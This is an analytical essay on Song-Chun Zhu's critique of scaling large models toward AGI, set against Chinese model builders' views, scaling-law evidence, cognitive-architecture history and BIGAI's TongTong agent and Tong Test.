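# Criticisms of Song-Chun Zhu's cognitive-architecture program and the case for scaling

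## Zhu's program and the Chinese case for large models

Song-Chun Zhu is a Chinese computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and is dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He became known for his work in computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images. He won the field's Marr Prize three times and ran a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020, according to *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*, a Peking University article about the general AI classes he leads there and at Tsinghua University.

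Zhu is also one of China's most persistent critics of large models. A large model is a neural network with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on a very large body of data. The most familiar are language models, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. Developers improve large models by scaling, which means adding parameters, data and computing power. They plan this using scaling laws, which are empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to those three quantities. Many developers expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhu thinks it cannot, because he believes a general intelligence needs values of its own to drive it and a cognitive architecture, a designed division of the mind into parts such as perception, memory and goals. Critics answer that BIGAI has shown nothing to rival a large model,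 and that researchers have tried to design minds by hand before and failed. They also doubt that TongTong, the institute's virtual child, proves much.

### Small data, big task

Zhu sums up his approach as "small data, big task", reversing a description of language models as "big data, small task". *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a model trains on trillions of word fragments for the simple task of predicting the next one. Zhu wants a machine that learns many kinds of task from few examples.

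Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, summarized a January 2025 interview in which Zhu gave three conditions for general intelligence. First, the machine must be able to complete unlimited tasks, including ones that nobody defined in advance. Second, it must find tasks for itself, which Zhu described with a Chinese idiom about people who see what needs doing without being told. A robot that washes dishes only on request would fail this condition, because it would have to notice the full sink and start washing on its own. Third, the machine's own values must drive its decisions, whereas large models are passively driven by data.

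That last condition is hard to check because it concerns where behavior comes from. Even if a large model could do any task a person set it and propose sensible tasks of its own, Zhu could still refuse to call it AGI on the ground that its goals came from training data and instructions. So part of his disagreement with the industry is about the definition of AGI. Zhu requires more than broad capability, but the Chinese term for AGI also means "general-purpose AI", and the translators of Yuan's article note that Chinese writers usually intend this looser sense.

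The framework behind the definition is called CUV. Zhu explains its three parts in Xiaojing (2026), *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, an interview for Tencent's technology news service. C is the cognitive architecture, which organizes information and decisions. U is the set of abilities, or "potential functions", that supports perception, language, movement and learning. V is the value system, which selects goals and directs behavior. Zhu told Xiaojing that general intelligence requires all three to develop together, and that the architecture limits which abilities an agent can ever form, however much data it gets. He also sorts AGI research into five layers, from top to bottom: philosophy, mathematical framework, models, algorithms and execution. He thinks most of the industry's new work is in the bottom two.

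Zhu's claim that language models do not lead naturally to AGI is older than most of this apparatus. By Xiaojing's account, he has held it since ChatGPT set off the boom in late 2022. In early 2024 he compared building large models to climbing Everest, and AGI to the moon. The climber gains height, but reaching the moon takes a different vehicle. He made the case again on July 19, 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he had last appeared in 2019. In the text of that speech, published by NetEase as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), he says the essence of intelligence lies in exploration driven by an inner value system, rather than in passively fitting outside data. Much of the speech concerned what he regards as an investment bubble.

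When Xiaojing asked Zhu whether a technology can be valuable in industry without leading to AGI, he answered that these were of course separate matters, and conceded that large models are useful for chat, content and help with code. He objects to treating that usefulness as evidence that they will lead to AGI.

### What the model builders say

Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua University and the founder of Zhipu, which makes the GLM series of models. In 2019 his laboratory was internationally known for its work on knowledge graphs, an alternative approach that uses networks of explicitly recorded facts and relations, but it shelved that work to move nearly everyone onto large models. Hannas and colleagues record that in 2024 he said the scaling law "still has a long way to go" but does not guarantee general AI by itself, and that human-level AI requires models embodied in the world, meaning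 able to act in it and get feedback from it.

Tang went further on January 10, 2026, at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit of several leading Chinese model builders. In ChinaTalk's abridged translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he lists what people have and models lack: the ability to combine sight, sound and touch into one perception; memory and continual learning; and self-awareness. He also worried that a developer could go from 30 terabytes of training data to 100 but might spend one or two billion (he named no currency) for very little gain. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), a fuller though rougher translation, includes his remark, missing from ChinaTalk's version, that scaling is a good method and also a lazy one. Next, Tang wants a machine that defines its own reward functions and even its own training tasks.

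This is very close to Zhu's second condition, and Tang's plans have since moved closer to it. In July 2026 he wrote to his staff that Zhipu would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercialization, and TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists autonomous agent systems and "fully self-training" among his four technical priorities. Unlike Zhu, Tang expects to get there by building on large models. At the summit he described a 2020 plan that borrowed from psychology. A large model would serve as the fast, intuitive system, stronger reasoning methods would serve as the slow, deliberate one, and a self-learning module would join them. One could fairly call this a cognitive architecture with a large model as its main component.

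Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), also wants to combine large generative models with other methods. Hannas and colleagues quote him from June 2024 on three faults of language models: they compute inefficiently, they do not truly understand the physical world, and they have trouble with boundaries, since written Chinese puts no spaces between words and software must decide where each unit ends. To fix these faults, he proposes joining the models to first principles of the physical world, or to "real models" and knowledge graphs. *大模型及其发展趋势*, an undated AIR document, credits ChatGPT with showing the way to AGI, which it puts ten or even twenty years away. It also calls for new algorithms, on the grounds that a brain runs on about 20 watts and no large model comes near that efficiency.

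The companies' researchers emphasize scale more. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI and leads its work on the Kimi models, told the January summit that every large model since 2019 rests on one first principle, the scaling law, which he described as a way of turning energy into intelligence. Architecture also matters a great deal to him, but in a different sense from Zhu's. He considers one architecture better than another if it gives a lower prediction error for the same network size and data, or the same error with less of either. His team changed the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts parameters during training, and reached the same test error with half the data. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) also reports his view that scaling is about more than computing power.

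Yang came closest to stating the practical case against programs like Zhu's. He said that someone may eventually build AGI with almost no priors, his word for the knowledge a model absorbs before it faces a task. But he expected AGI that relies on heavy pretraining to arrive sooner, and thought the field should build it first.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, thought that continued scaling could yield agents that work for long periods on loosely specified instructions. He added that today's agents interact with the world mostly through a computer, and that the more interesting work would probably need robots. He also acknowledged that a vision model can make out very fine detail yet fail to tell left from right. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, saw no sign that progress was slowing in models for business. In his view, larger pretraining and sustained further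 training on real tasks kept improving them without much radical innovation.

None of these people describes today's large models as complete, and Tang and Zhang explicitly call for more than size, so they disagree with Zhu less than the slogans suggest. Both sides want machines that have memory, understand the physical world and set their own tasks. They disagree about whether training large models further, with better data and richer environments, can produce these abilities, or whether somebody has to design separate parts for them. They disagree more about values. Yang said that making a model involves deciding what values it should pursue, which leaves the choice with the developer. Zhu wants values to drive the agent from within, though somebody also has to build those values into a designed architecture.

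### Huang Tiejun's change of mind

Huang Tiejun, a prominent advocate of large models, is an exception to this picture of a narrow dispute. He chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is separate from Zhu's similarly named BIGAI. In 2023 he named three paths to general AI: "information models" built on big data and big computing power, embodied models that learn by trial and reward, and emulation of the brain. He called large language models a "static emergence" from data and expected general AI to need all three paths. In July 2024 he still insisted that models must take in input from several senses in real time.

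By 2026 Huang Tiejun spoke quite differently. In an interview, available in English in Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, he said that the path to AGI had been found in the autoregressive route, in which a model learns by predicting the next token, which can be a piece of text, an image, a video or a robot's movement. He said BAAI had settled on this as the only universal path. He thinks that language data has run short but that scaling laws will hold as long as researchers can feed in deeper data, such as measurements from scientific experiments.

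Huang cites Emu3, a BAAI model described in a February 2026 paper in *Nature*. Emu3 handles text, images and video by next-token prediction alone, and by Huang's account it matches leading specialized systems at recognizing and generating them. An adapted version did as well as purpose-built robotics models on CALVIN, a test of long sequences of robot manipulation. This is good evidence that one training method can work across many kinds of data, which weakens the case for designing a separate module for each sense. It has little bearing on self-chosen tasks or inner values. Huang described extending the method to all data as a belief that his institute must keep testing.

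Huang also rejects the order of Zhu's five layers, which start with philosophy and mathematics and end with working systems. He said that before 2018 people built AI by first understanding the principles and then designing the system, controlling every piece of its logic "almost like gods". He thinks this is backwards, because the Wright brothers flew before anyone had a mature theory of aerodynamics, and a field that waited for a full theory of intelligence might build nothing in 300 years.

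Huang and Zhu disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Huang says that AGI already exists if the term means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do, but that the question is open if it requires self-awareness. Zhu could accept every measurement behind the first claim and still deny that AGI exists. The change in Huang's position still matters to the debate, because the claim that most strongly rules out other approaches now comes from the large-model side. According to Yuan, Zhu said that general AI does not follow a single path.

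Huang did not name Zhu, although Hannas and colleagues list Huang as vice dean of the Peking University institute where Zhu is dean. No published exchange between Zhu and a named advocate of large models has come to light in Chinese or English. The closest is a paragraph in Xiaojing's introduction. She writes that leading Chinese companies generally accept that large models are not the end point of AGI, but consider them the most efficient tool and commercial path available and will not lightly give up the position they have built. She adds that each side has its reasons and its interests. Her summary describes Tang's position well but is a poor description of Huang's.

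### How many Chinese scientists agree with Zhu?

The main evidence that other Chinese scientists share Zhu's doubts about large language models comes from Hannas and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. In January 2025 they published a collection of criticisms from senior Chinese scientists. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, said that the models use too much data, forget what they have learned, reason poorly and fail to detect their own errors. Li Wu, who directs a state laboratory of cognitive neuroscience, said that adding parameters would not produce true intelligence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that only a machine that mirrors the brain's structure would achieve it.

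To see whether research matched the quoted statements, the CSET team searched for papers published since 2021 that dealt with both general AI and language models and had mainly Chinese authors. They found 35 in a database of scholarly literature and 43 more on the web, and discarded 15 as off topic. From the remaining 63, they picked 24 as examples of work on the faults that keep large models from generality. They concluded from the papers and the quotations that major elements of China's AI community doubt that large models can reach general AI through scale and are considering or pursuing other paths.

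The collection shows that others share Zhu's dissent and that people in senior posts will say so publicly. It cannot show how common the view is, because the team chose the papers for addressing flaws in large models and nobody counted the scientists who disagree. The selection also draws heavily on Zhu's circle, with his name on six of the 24 papers and BIGAI listed as an affiliation on ten. Li Wu's remark comes from a roundtable that BIGAI wrote up on its website.

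Researchers can also work on a flaw in large models without giving up on them. The 24 papers include one on more efficient ways to fine-tune language models and another, co-written by Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, on controlling their output. Yang founded the large-model company Moonshot, so it would be strange to count him as a critic of large models. The quotations are also dated. Zeng's is from October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Huang has since moved a long way from the position that Hannas and colleagues recorded.

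### Public money and scarce chips

Government policy has supported both camps. On May 30, 2023, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI, which Hannas and colleagues describe. Four of the five items in the technology section concern large models, covering algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. The fifth calls for "new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired and embodied intelligence, and for a unified theoretical framework, testing standards and programming languages. This could almost be a description of BIGAI, which has since offered a test of general intelligence (the Tong Test) and its own programming language. The number of items is a crude measure, but it suggests that the city saw large models as the main approach and Zhu's kind of work as worth supporting alongside them. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the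 Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for the same mix of efforts at the national level.

Hannas and colleagues also suspect a political motive, which is that an AI with built-in values would be easier for the Party to control than an opaque statistical model. This is their inference. The passages they quote from Zhu are about whether people can trust a machine whose values they do not share.

Hardware is the more immediate pressure. Lin told the January summit that the United States may have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. Lin added that American companies put a great deal of theirs into next-generation research, while serving customers uses up most of Alibaba's. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao counted electric power and infrastructure among China's strong advantages. He said the main bottlenecks were the software ecosystem and production capacity, above all in lithography,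 the step that prints circuits onto chips.

If AGI goes to whoever scales furthest, China starts well behind. Zhu has pressed this point since at least January 2025, when he complained to Yuan of an American narrative that data, computing power and chips are barriers no other country can cross. A route that needs little data would lower those barriers. This makes his program attractive to the Chinese government whether or not it works, so an official's enthusiasm is weak evidence that it does. Zhu told Xiaojing that China must develop its own chips, but that buying them in bulk without the right architecture and real demand wastes money.

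The model builders, however, have responded to scarcity by trying to get more out of each chip and each word of training data, as Yang did with his optimizer, rather than by turning to Zhu's program. Tang now speaks of "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability per unit of investment. Lin hoped that being poor would force Chinese teams to design models and chips together. He put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years at 20%, and called that very optimistic.

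## The theoretical argument over built-in structure and scale

Zhu's case against scaling rests largely on analogies with students and animals, especially the crow. In *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, an English essay from around 2020, he describes wild crows in Japan that drop nuts on the road for cars to crack. They learn to do this at a crosswalk, where they can fetch the kernels once the traffic stops. A crow learns without labeled examples or a teacher, in only one lifetime, and with a brain that runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts. Zhu thinks that deep learning on big data produces systems like parrots, which can repeat "hello" if they hear it often enough but cannot explain what it means.

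### Limits that data cannot move

Zhu offers the crow as proof that intelligence from little data is possible. That leaves open whether big data can get there too, and here he relies on an argument about architecture. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

Premise 1: Every species has concepts that it cannot learn, however anyone teaches it.

Premise 2: The species' inborn architecture sets those limits.

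Premise 3: A large model also has an architecture, which its developers fix before training, and which lacks something that general intelligence needs.

Conclusion: No amount of data will turn a large model into a general intelligence.

The claims about animals, which most people would accept, don't support the claim that large models lack something essential. A dog's failure to learn algebra shows that dogs have a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit lies for a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The analogy also leaves out half of scaling. Giving a dog more lessons is like training a fixed network on more data, but developers also enlarge the network, and a dog's brain can't be enlarged.

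Zhu divides the learning behind a person's abilities into billions of years of evolution, the growth of human culture, and a few decades of individual experience, and notes that AI research typically considers only the last. Zhu himself then asks whether evolution was just big data, which engineers could replicate. He does not answer directly, and turns to the open question of how to define the range of tasks that drives people. Whether evolution counts as data matters because the crow learned from little data only if the evolution of its ancestors is ignored. Training on trillions of words may be a crude substitute for evolution rather than for childhood, in which case comparing it with a single crow's lifetime is unfair.

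Zhu also compares accumulating training data to hoarding exam papers. A student who drills on every past paper may score well without understanding the subject. When his students at the University of California, Los Angeles, complained that he gave too few examples, he replied that drilling was not the essence of learning. In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) attribute GPT-4's exam results to cramming. The reasoning is that a high score is evidence of understanding only if the questions are new, and that a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen them before. This is a good reason to distrust a test, but it doesn't establish a limit on what a model can learn. If a student who drilled on past papers goes on to solve problems that nobody has set before, the drilling evidently helped.

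### Words without things

Ma and colleagues take their title from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a brain kept alive in a vat and wired to a supercomputer that gives it the illusion of ordinary life. Putnam argued that such a brain could talk fluently but that its word "vat" would not refer to real vats, because nothing connects the word to them. Ma and colleagues think a language model is in the same position. They argue that words mean something to a speaker only if the speaker can connect them with things in the world. A language model learns from text, where words connect only with other words, so they conclude that it does not understand what it writes. They borrow the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's image of a merry-go-round, in which each symbol leads only to more symbols.

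Ma and colleagues propose action as the remedy. In their example, a child cannot learn what a cup is from its shape, since bowls are also round and some teacups have no handle. The child learns by drinking from a cup, feeling its weight and the heat of the liquid, and quenching their thirst. They also cite a psychology experiment with a machine that lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are placed on it. Children who only watch can't be sure which objects are blickets, and the children who do best choose trials that settle the matter quickly. Ma and colleagues conclude that general intelligence needs a cognitive architecture that unites knowing with acting.

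Putnam's brain in a vat reasons, plans and holds conversations as well as anyone, and its only defect is in what its words refer to. So even if a language model is a brain in a vat, we can't infer from that which problems it can solve. Ma and colleagues separately claim that a system fed only passive data cannot cope with new situations, but that claim needs to be tested by experiment.

Their plan to train agents in a realistic simulated world, which they call the "Tong-verse", makes the analogy more awkward still. An agent that learned about cups there would have handled only simulated cups, which puts it closer to Putnam's brain than a language model is. They could answer that the agent only needs to act and see the result, whether or not the cup is real. That seems reasonable, but then a large model that acts in a simulator, on a computer or through a robot can meet the condition too.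 The argument would then count against training on text alone, not against large models in general.

### What happened to hand-written knowledge

Critics of designed minds can point out that researchers have already spent decades trying to build them. For roughly its first thirty years, AI was mostly symbolic, meaning that people wrote the concepts and rules a program used to reason. Zhu himself was disappointed by a graduate AI course he took as an undergraduate in the late 1980s, because it covered little but symbolic reasoning, which seemed to him out of touch with real intelligence. In his history of the field, he recalls a 1966 report which concluded that machine translation had failed after a $20 million effort because the programs lacked common sense.

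The expert systems of the 1980s, which stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, show how the trouble arose. XCON, one of the most successful, completed customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers, using rules such as "if the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller". It worked and saved the company money. But the company kept releasing new parts, so the rules grew from a few hundred to several thousand, and a team had to keep rewriting them and checking that new rules did not interfere with old ones. None of this work carried over to other jobs, and XCON could not make a sensible guess about a part that nobody had described to it.

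Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argues from such episodes in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computing power win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says that building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from search and learning on a larger scale.

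Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives four examples of general methods outperforming those built on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and deep learning later beat those statistical methods. In computer vision, Zhu's own field, researchers used to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks now do much better with few such assumptions.

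### Which parts of Zhu's design the lesson touches

Sutton warns researchers against building simple ways of thinking about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" into AI systems. Zhu tries to build in such structure in much of his research. He mainly represents a scene as a graph of its spatial, temporal and causal relations, and he wants a robot to keep track of what people know and intend.

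Hand-written descriptions of actions are the part of his program most vulnerable to this criticism. Some designs, such as BIGAI's ValuePlanner, rely on a symbolic planner, a program that searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal. Somebody has to write down what must be true before each action and what changes afterward. A new kitchen appliance can therefore require new descriptions, just as a new VAX part required new rules.

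Sutton's lesson applies less clearly to values. Zhu once put several kinds of chair in his office and laboratory and watched where his students sat. His essay describes how two of his doctoral students then simulated a seated body, calculated the pressure on six parts of it, and used the data to work out how each kind of pressure made a seat less attractive. But people had already decided that comfort depended only on pressure on those six parts. Sutton's lesson applies to that decision, since people choose chairs for many other reasons, such as sitting next to a friend. It does not apply to merely giving an agent a goal, since people also had to give the Go programs the goal of winning.

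A fixed division into modules falls somewhere in between. It encodes little about the contents of the world, but it can prevent a system from learning a better division. BAAI's Emu3 succeeded with a single training method, which is some reason to worry about this.

Zhu's defenders can fairly object that he was never a pure symbolist. He describes himself as one of the first researchers to promote statistical modeling, and in 2005 his institute in Hubei was already collecting annotated images for machines to learn from. His And-Or graphs are probabilistic grammars. An "and" node breaks a thing into its parts, an "or" node lists the forms it can take, and the probability of each form is learned. XCON is a poor comparison because nobody has to write a rule for every scene.

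The history of speech recognition offers little support for Zhu's position. In the 1970s, statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat systems that relied on hand-written knowledge. Like Zhu's models, hidden Markov models combine a structure chosen by people with probabilities learned from data, yet they later lost to neural networks with less built-in structure.

This history is a good reason to doubt any part of Zhu's program that requires people to keep adding knowledge of the world by hand. But it cannot show that all design is futile, because the systems that succeeded were designed too. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, a built-in way of looking for the same pattern everywhere in an image. His examples are also all tasks with a clear score, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence, whereas general intelligence as Zhu describes it has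 to choose its own tasks. And the lesson depends on computation getting cheaper, which does not increase the supply of human text. The failure of hand-built systems is therefore at best indirect evidence that scaling will produce general intelligence.

### What the scaling law predicts

The direct case for scaling starts from measurement. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted the results to a formula:

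L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L is the model's prediction error, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with unlimited size and data because nobody can predict text perfectly. A·N^(−α) is the extra error due to the model's limited size. A sets how large this error is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for the error due to limited data.

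If α is about 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the size-dependent term of the error by about 21% (2^(−0.34) ≈ 0.79), and halving that term takes nearly eight times as many parameters. The total error falls much less. A refit of the formula in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives an α of 0.35 and an irreducible error of about 1.9. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size-dependent term is then only 0.08, and doubling the model would take less than 0.02 off a total of about 2.0.

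Tiny reductions in error can accompany large gains in ability. To test their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same computing power as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, but over four times as much text. By the refitted formula, its error is only about 0.01 lower than Gopher's, yet it scored over seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase size and data in equal proportion. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

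The general pattern has held up better than the exact numbers. The replication in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found problems with the original coefficients, but its corrected fit agreed with the two other methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting parameters and got a ratio of about 20 each time. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) addresses the continuing difficulty of estimating the coefficients.

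A version of Zhu's argument about animals also follows from the formula. For a network of fixed size N, the error never falls below E + A·N^(−α), however much data a developer adds, but this limit falls as the network grows.

L measures error on text, so predicting general intelligence from it requires the further premise that a low enough error brings the right abilities with it. That premise has some merit, since reliably predicting the last line of a long calculation requires some way of doing the calculation, and predicting a chemist's lab notes requires some chemistry. It is much less obvious that predicting what people write would give a machine aims of its own. However low L gets, it cannot satisfy Zhu's condition that an agent be driven by its own values, because that condition is not about accuracy.

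Zhu is right that the scaling law does not show that scale is sufficient for AGI, but model builders such as Tang Jie do not claim that it is. A company can keep scaling simply because it expects the next model to be better. To argue against that, Zhu would have to show that the gains are running out or that his own approach offers larger ones.

### Are the two routes converging?

The choice between structure and scale is partly a false one, because a transformer is itself a designed structure. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) cites a finding by Tay and colleagues that scaling-law coefficients vary significantly between architectures, so a good design can increase the gains from scaling. But this kind of structure concerns how a network processes information, and the network still has to learn about cups and kitchens from data.

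Developers have since added more recognizable parts of a mind around the network. A language agent is a program that lets a language model act repeatedly toward a goal, usually with separate software for memory, planning and tool use. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older cognitive architectures with eight general frameworks for such agents and 42 more specialized systems. Fan and Lan graded how deeply modern systems implement each old mechanism, from a resemblance in name only to a working control that changes with experience. For nine of the ten architectures, they found at least one modern system in which a comparable mechanism controls what the agent does. Most of these systems seem to have arrived at the mechanism independently.

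Modern systems lack the connections between mechanisms. When Soar, an architecture from the 1980s, cannot decide what to do next, it identifies the type of impasse, opens a protected subproblem, and turns the solution into a rule for next time. PALADIN matches types of error to ways of recovering, Shepherd can return to an earlier state and try another branch, and Reflexion changes its later behavior after a failure. Fan and Lan found no system that joins these steps as Soar does, and they list five such gaps. They had proposed a sixth, in how an agent selects, checks and repairs its skills, but then found that a system called GraSP had already closed it.

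Fan and Lan's grades are provisional because only one person did the coding. They also recorded the deepest example they could find of each mechanism, which may be far from typical, and they do not claim that filling the gaps would improve performance. Still, their review is decent evidence that the two routes have moved closer together. It also gives Zhu some support, because developers have added other components to language models, and Fan and Lan attribute the missing connections partly to designing those components separately, whereas older architectures often specified the links centrally.

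The parts are not much like Zhu's, however. The language model still interprets and proposes actions, and several systems learn what to store in memory or which skill to use. People design the parts, but much of what goes in them is learned. Sutton would probably object to this less than to a hand-written model of a kitchen. It is also close to what Ma and colleagues asked for in 2023, a scalable mechanism that combines knowledge with data.

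There is little sign of convergence on values. Fan and Lan propose an agent design that tracks an intention, a workspace, memory, skills, uncertainty, a budget and any failure in progress. This gives the agent a goal to stick to, but nothing like the V in Zhu's CUV framework, from which the agent would choose a goal.

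## What the TongTong demonstrations and papers show

TongTong is Zhu's attempt to build an agent that chooses its own goals. The program controls a virtual little girl in a simulated home, and BIGAI exhibited it in Beijing in January 2024. According to the South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*, once its developers had programmed it to like tidiness, it would straighten a crooked picture frame without an order from anyone, fetching a stool if the frame hung too high. If somebody spilled milk, it would find a towel and wipe it up.

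Zhu calls for this behavior when he says a general intelligence must find its own tasks. Whether the behavior supports his larger argument depends on how TongTong produces it and how reliably, and little information about either is public.

### Versions and claimed ages

BIGAI compared the 2024 version to a child of three or four. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) attributes that age to a rating standard for general AI and to the Tong Test, which Zhu's team designed.

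The ages reported later are hard to reconcile. When BIGAI unveiled version 2.0 in March 2025, Global Times (2025) put its age at five to six. It gave the age at debut as two to three, a year younger than the original claim. Yin, Lu and Li (2025), in *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End*, reported that the researchers expected the full abilities of a six-year-old by late 2025. In the abstract for his ICLR talk that spring, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, Zhu still gave the Tong Test result as three to four. He may have written it before version 2.0 was ready.

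Version 3.0 followed on March 29, 2026. He Liang (2026), in *全球首个通用智能人"通通"3.0版亮相*, again compared it to a child of five to six, so the claimed age had not changed in a year. TongTong could have made real progress within that two-year range, and Zhu spoke of breakthroughs in cognitive, social and spatial intelligence. The 2025 figure may also have been generous. He Liang's article contains no scores that would resolve the question.

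In the article, Wu Yu, an engineer at BIGAI, said that version 3.0 displays its whole reasoning process, which makes its decisions traceable and avoids the "hallucinations" of large models at their source. Displaying the reasoning helps people find mistakes, but it doesn't prevent them. Fan Lifeng, a BIGAI researcher, said that the agent sends learning tasks to its modules and can acquire knowledge by reading and watching videos. To evaluate that claim, one would want to know what the agent could do before and after it studied the material.

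### What a demonstration can show

The exhibition was some evidence of TongTong's ability. A program that fetches a stool to reach a picture has to detect the problem, represent that a stool adds height, and put the steps in order.

A staged success looks the same whether the system succeeds every time or one time in ten, and there is no known count of TongTong's attempts. Even five successes in a row would be fairly weak evidence of reliability, because a system that works only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

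A visitor also can't tell which behaviors the developers scripted. If the developers know that the exhibition will include a crooked frame and spilled milk, they can write a rule for each. Or they may have scripted less, writing general descriptions of actions and leaving a symbolic planner to combine them. In that case, TongTong's use of the stool would be less impressive, because planning textbooks have long used a similar puzzle, in which a monkey must push a box under some hanging bananas and climb on it. A planner solves this easily once someone has specified that boxes can be pushed and climbed on.

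A more informative trial would put TongTong in a home its developers had never seen, with problems they had not chosen, and count every attempt. It would also give the same simulated body to a scripted agent and to an ordinary language model. If either did as well as TongTong, the demonstration would give no reason to prefer Zhu's architecture.

### How the Tong Test works

Zhu's team designed the Tong Test partly to deal with unseen situations. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, with Zhu as a co-author, define a task as a pair:

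T = (φ_initial, φ_target)

Each φ is a set of world states that share certain features. In the simplest example, the cup is empty in every state in φ_initial and full of water in every state in φ_target, while the rest of the room can vary. To generate a task, the platform samples a start and a target from one of Zhu's scene graphs, then builds a matching 3D room. Peng and colleagues say that testers must regenerate the scenes each time so that nobody can train an agent on the test scenes.

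The test has five ability dimensions (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning), each with five levels of rising difficulty. A sixth dimension covers values, and its five levels run from survival needs through emotional and social values to group values. Cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision, level 3 in movement, level 3 in reasoning and level 2 in values. An agent's result is a list of six numbers, giving the highest level at which it can complete the tasks in each dimension.

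To test values, the examiners give the agent no instructions. They might leave a cup on the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it somewhere safer. This is a sensible way to look for initiative, but an agent with a single rule about cups and edges would pass, as would a language model with a standing instruction to keep the room safe. The test can show that an agent acts without a new order, but not that the agent's own values produced the action, which Zhu's definition of AGI also requires.

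The tasks are endless only in that a fixed set of ingredients can be combined in endless ways. TongSIM, BIGAI's simulation platform, supports 28 kinds of interaction with objects. A developer who knows the list can prepare an agent for all 28 before testing it in varied rooms. Success would show that the agent can handle new arrangements, which is useful to know, but it would be weak evidence that the agent can handle anything outside the list. Peng and colleagues accept that examiners can run only a finite sample of tasks in practice.

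The test also favors Zhu's idea of intelligence, since its dimensions follow the abilities and values in his CUV framework. Ben Goertzel, the chief executive of SingularityNET and a longtime AGI researcher, called the test "fairly reasonable" in Mindplex's *This test is useful* and said it tests human-like AGI rather than AGI in general.

The people who built TongTong also chose the tasks, the levels and the comparison with children. Laboratories commonly write their own benchmarks, and this is not improper, but their age claims would be much more convincing if somebody else had run the test. Peng and colleagues published no scores for TongTong or any other agent.

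### Scores for large models

BIGAI has published many scores for other systems. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Zhu also co-authored, describes a platform with 115 indoor scenes and an outdoor city, and reports baseline results on five benchmarks. In the table, PPO and MAPPO are standard reinforcement learning methods, and A* with MPPI is a conventional route planner for robots.

| Benchmark | Best automatic system | Its result | Human result |
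|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting paper balls in several rooms | PPO | 60% success | 100% success |
| Searching as a team after a flood | MAPPO | 19.24 reward per agent | none given |
| Crossing a crowd | A* with MPPI | 43.1 out of 100 | 92.7 out of 100 |
| Eight household tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.53 out of 100 | none given |
| Seating guests by their preferences | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8 | none given |

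The household tasks matter most because they resemble what TongTong did at the exhibition. Sun and colleagues tested 17 large models by connecting them to the simulator with prompts alone and no extra training. The models were decent at choosing gifts, where GPT-5 scored 69.06, but very poor at building blocks and jigsaw puzzles. These results are evidence for Zhu's complaint that the large models of 2025 were bad at acting in a room.

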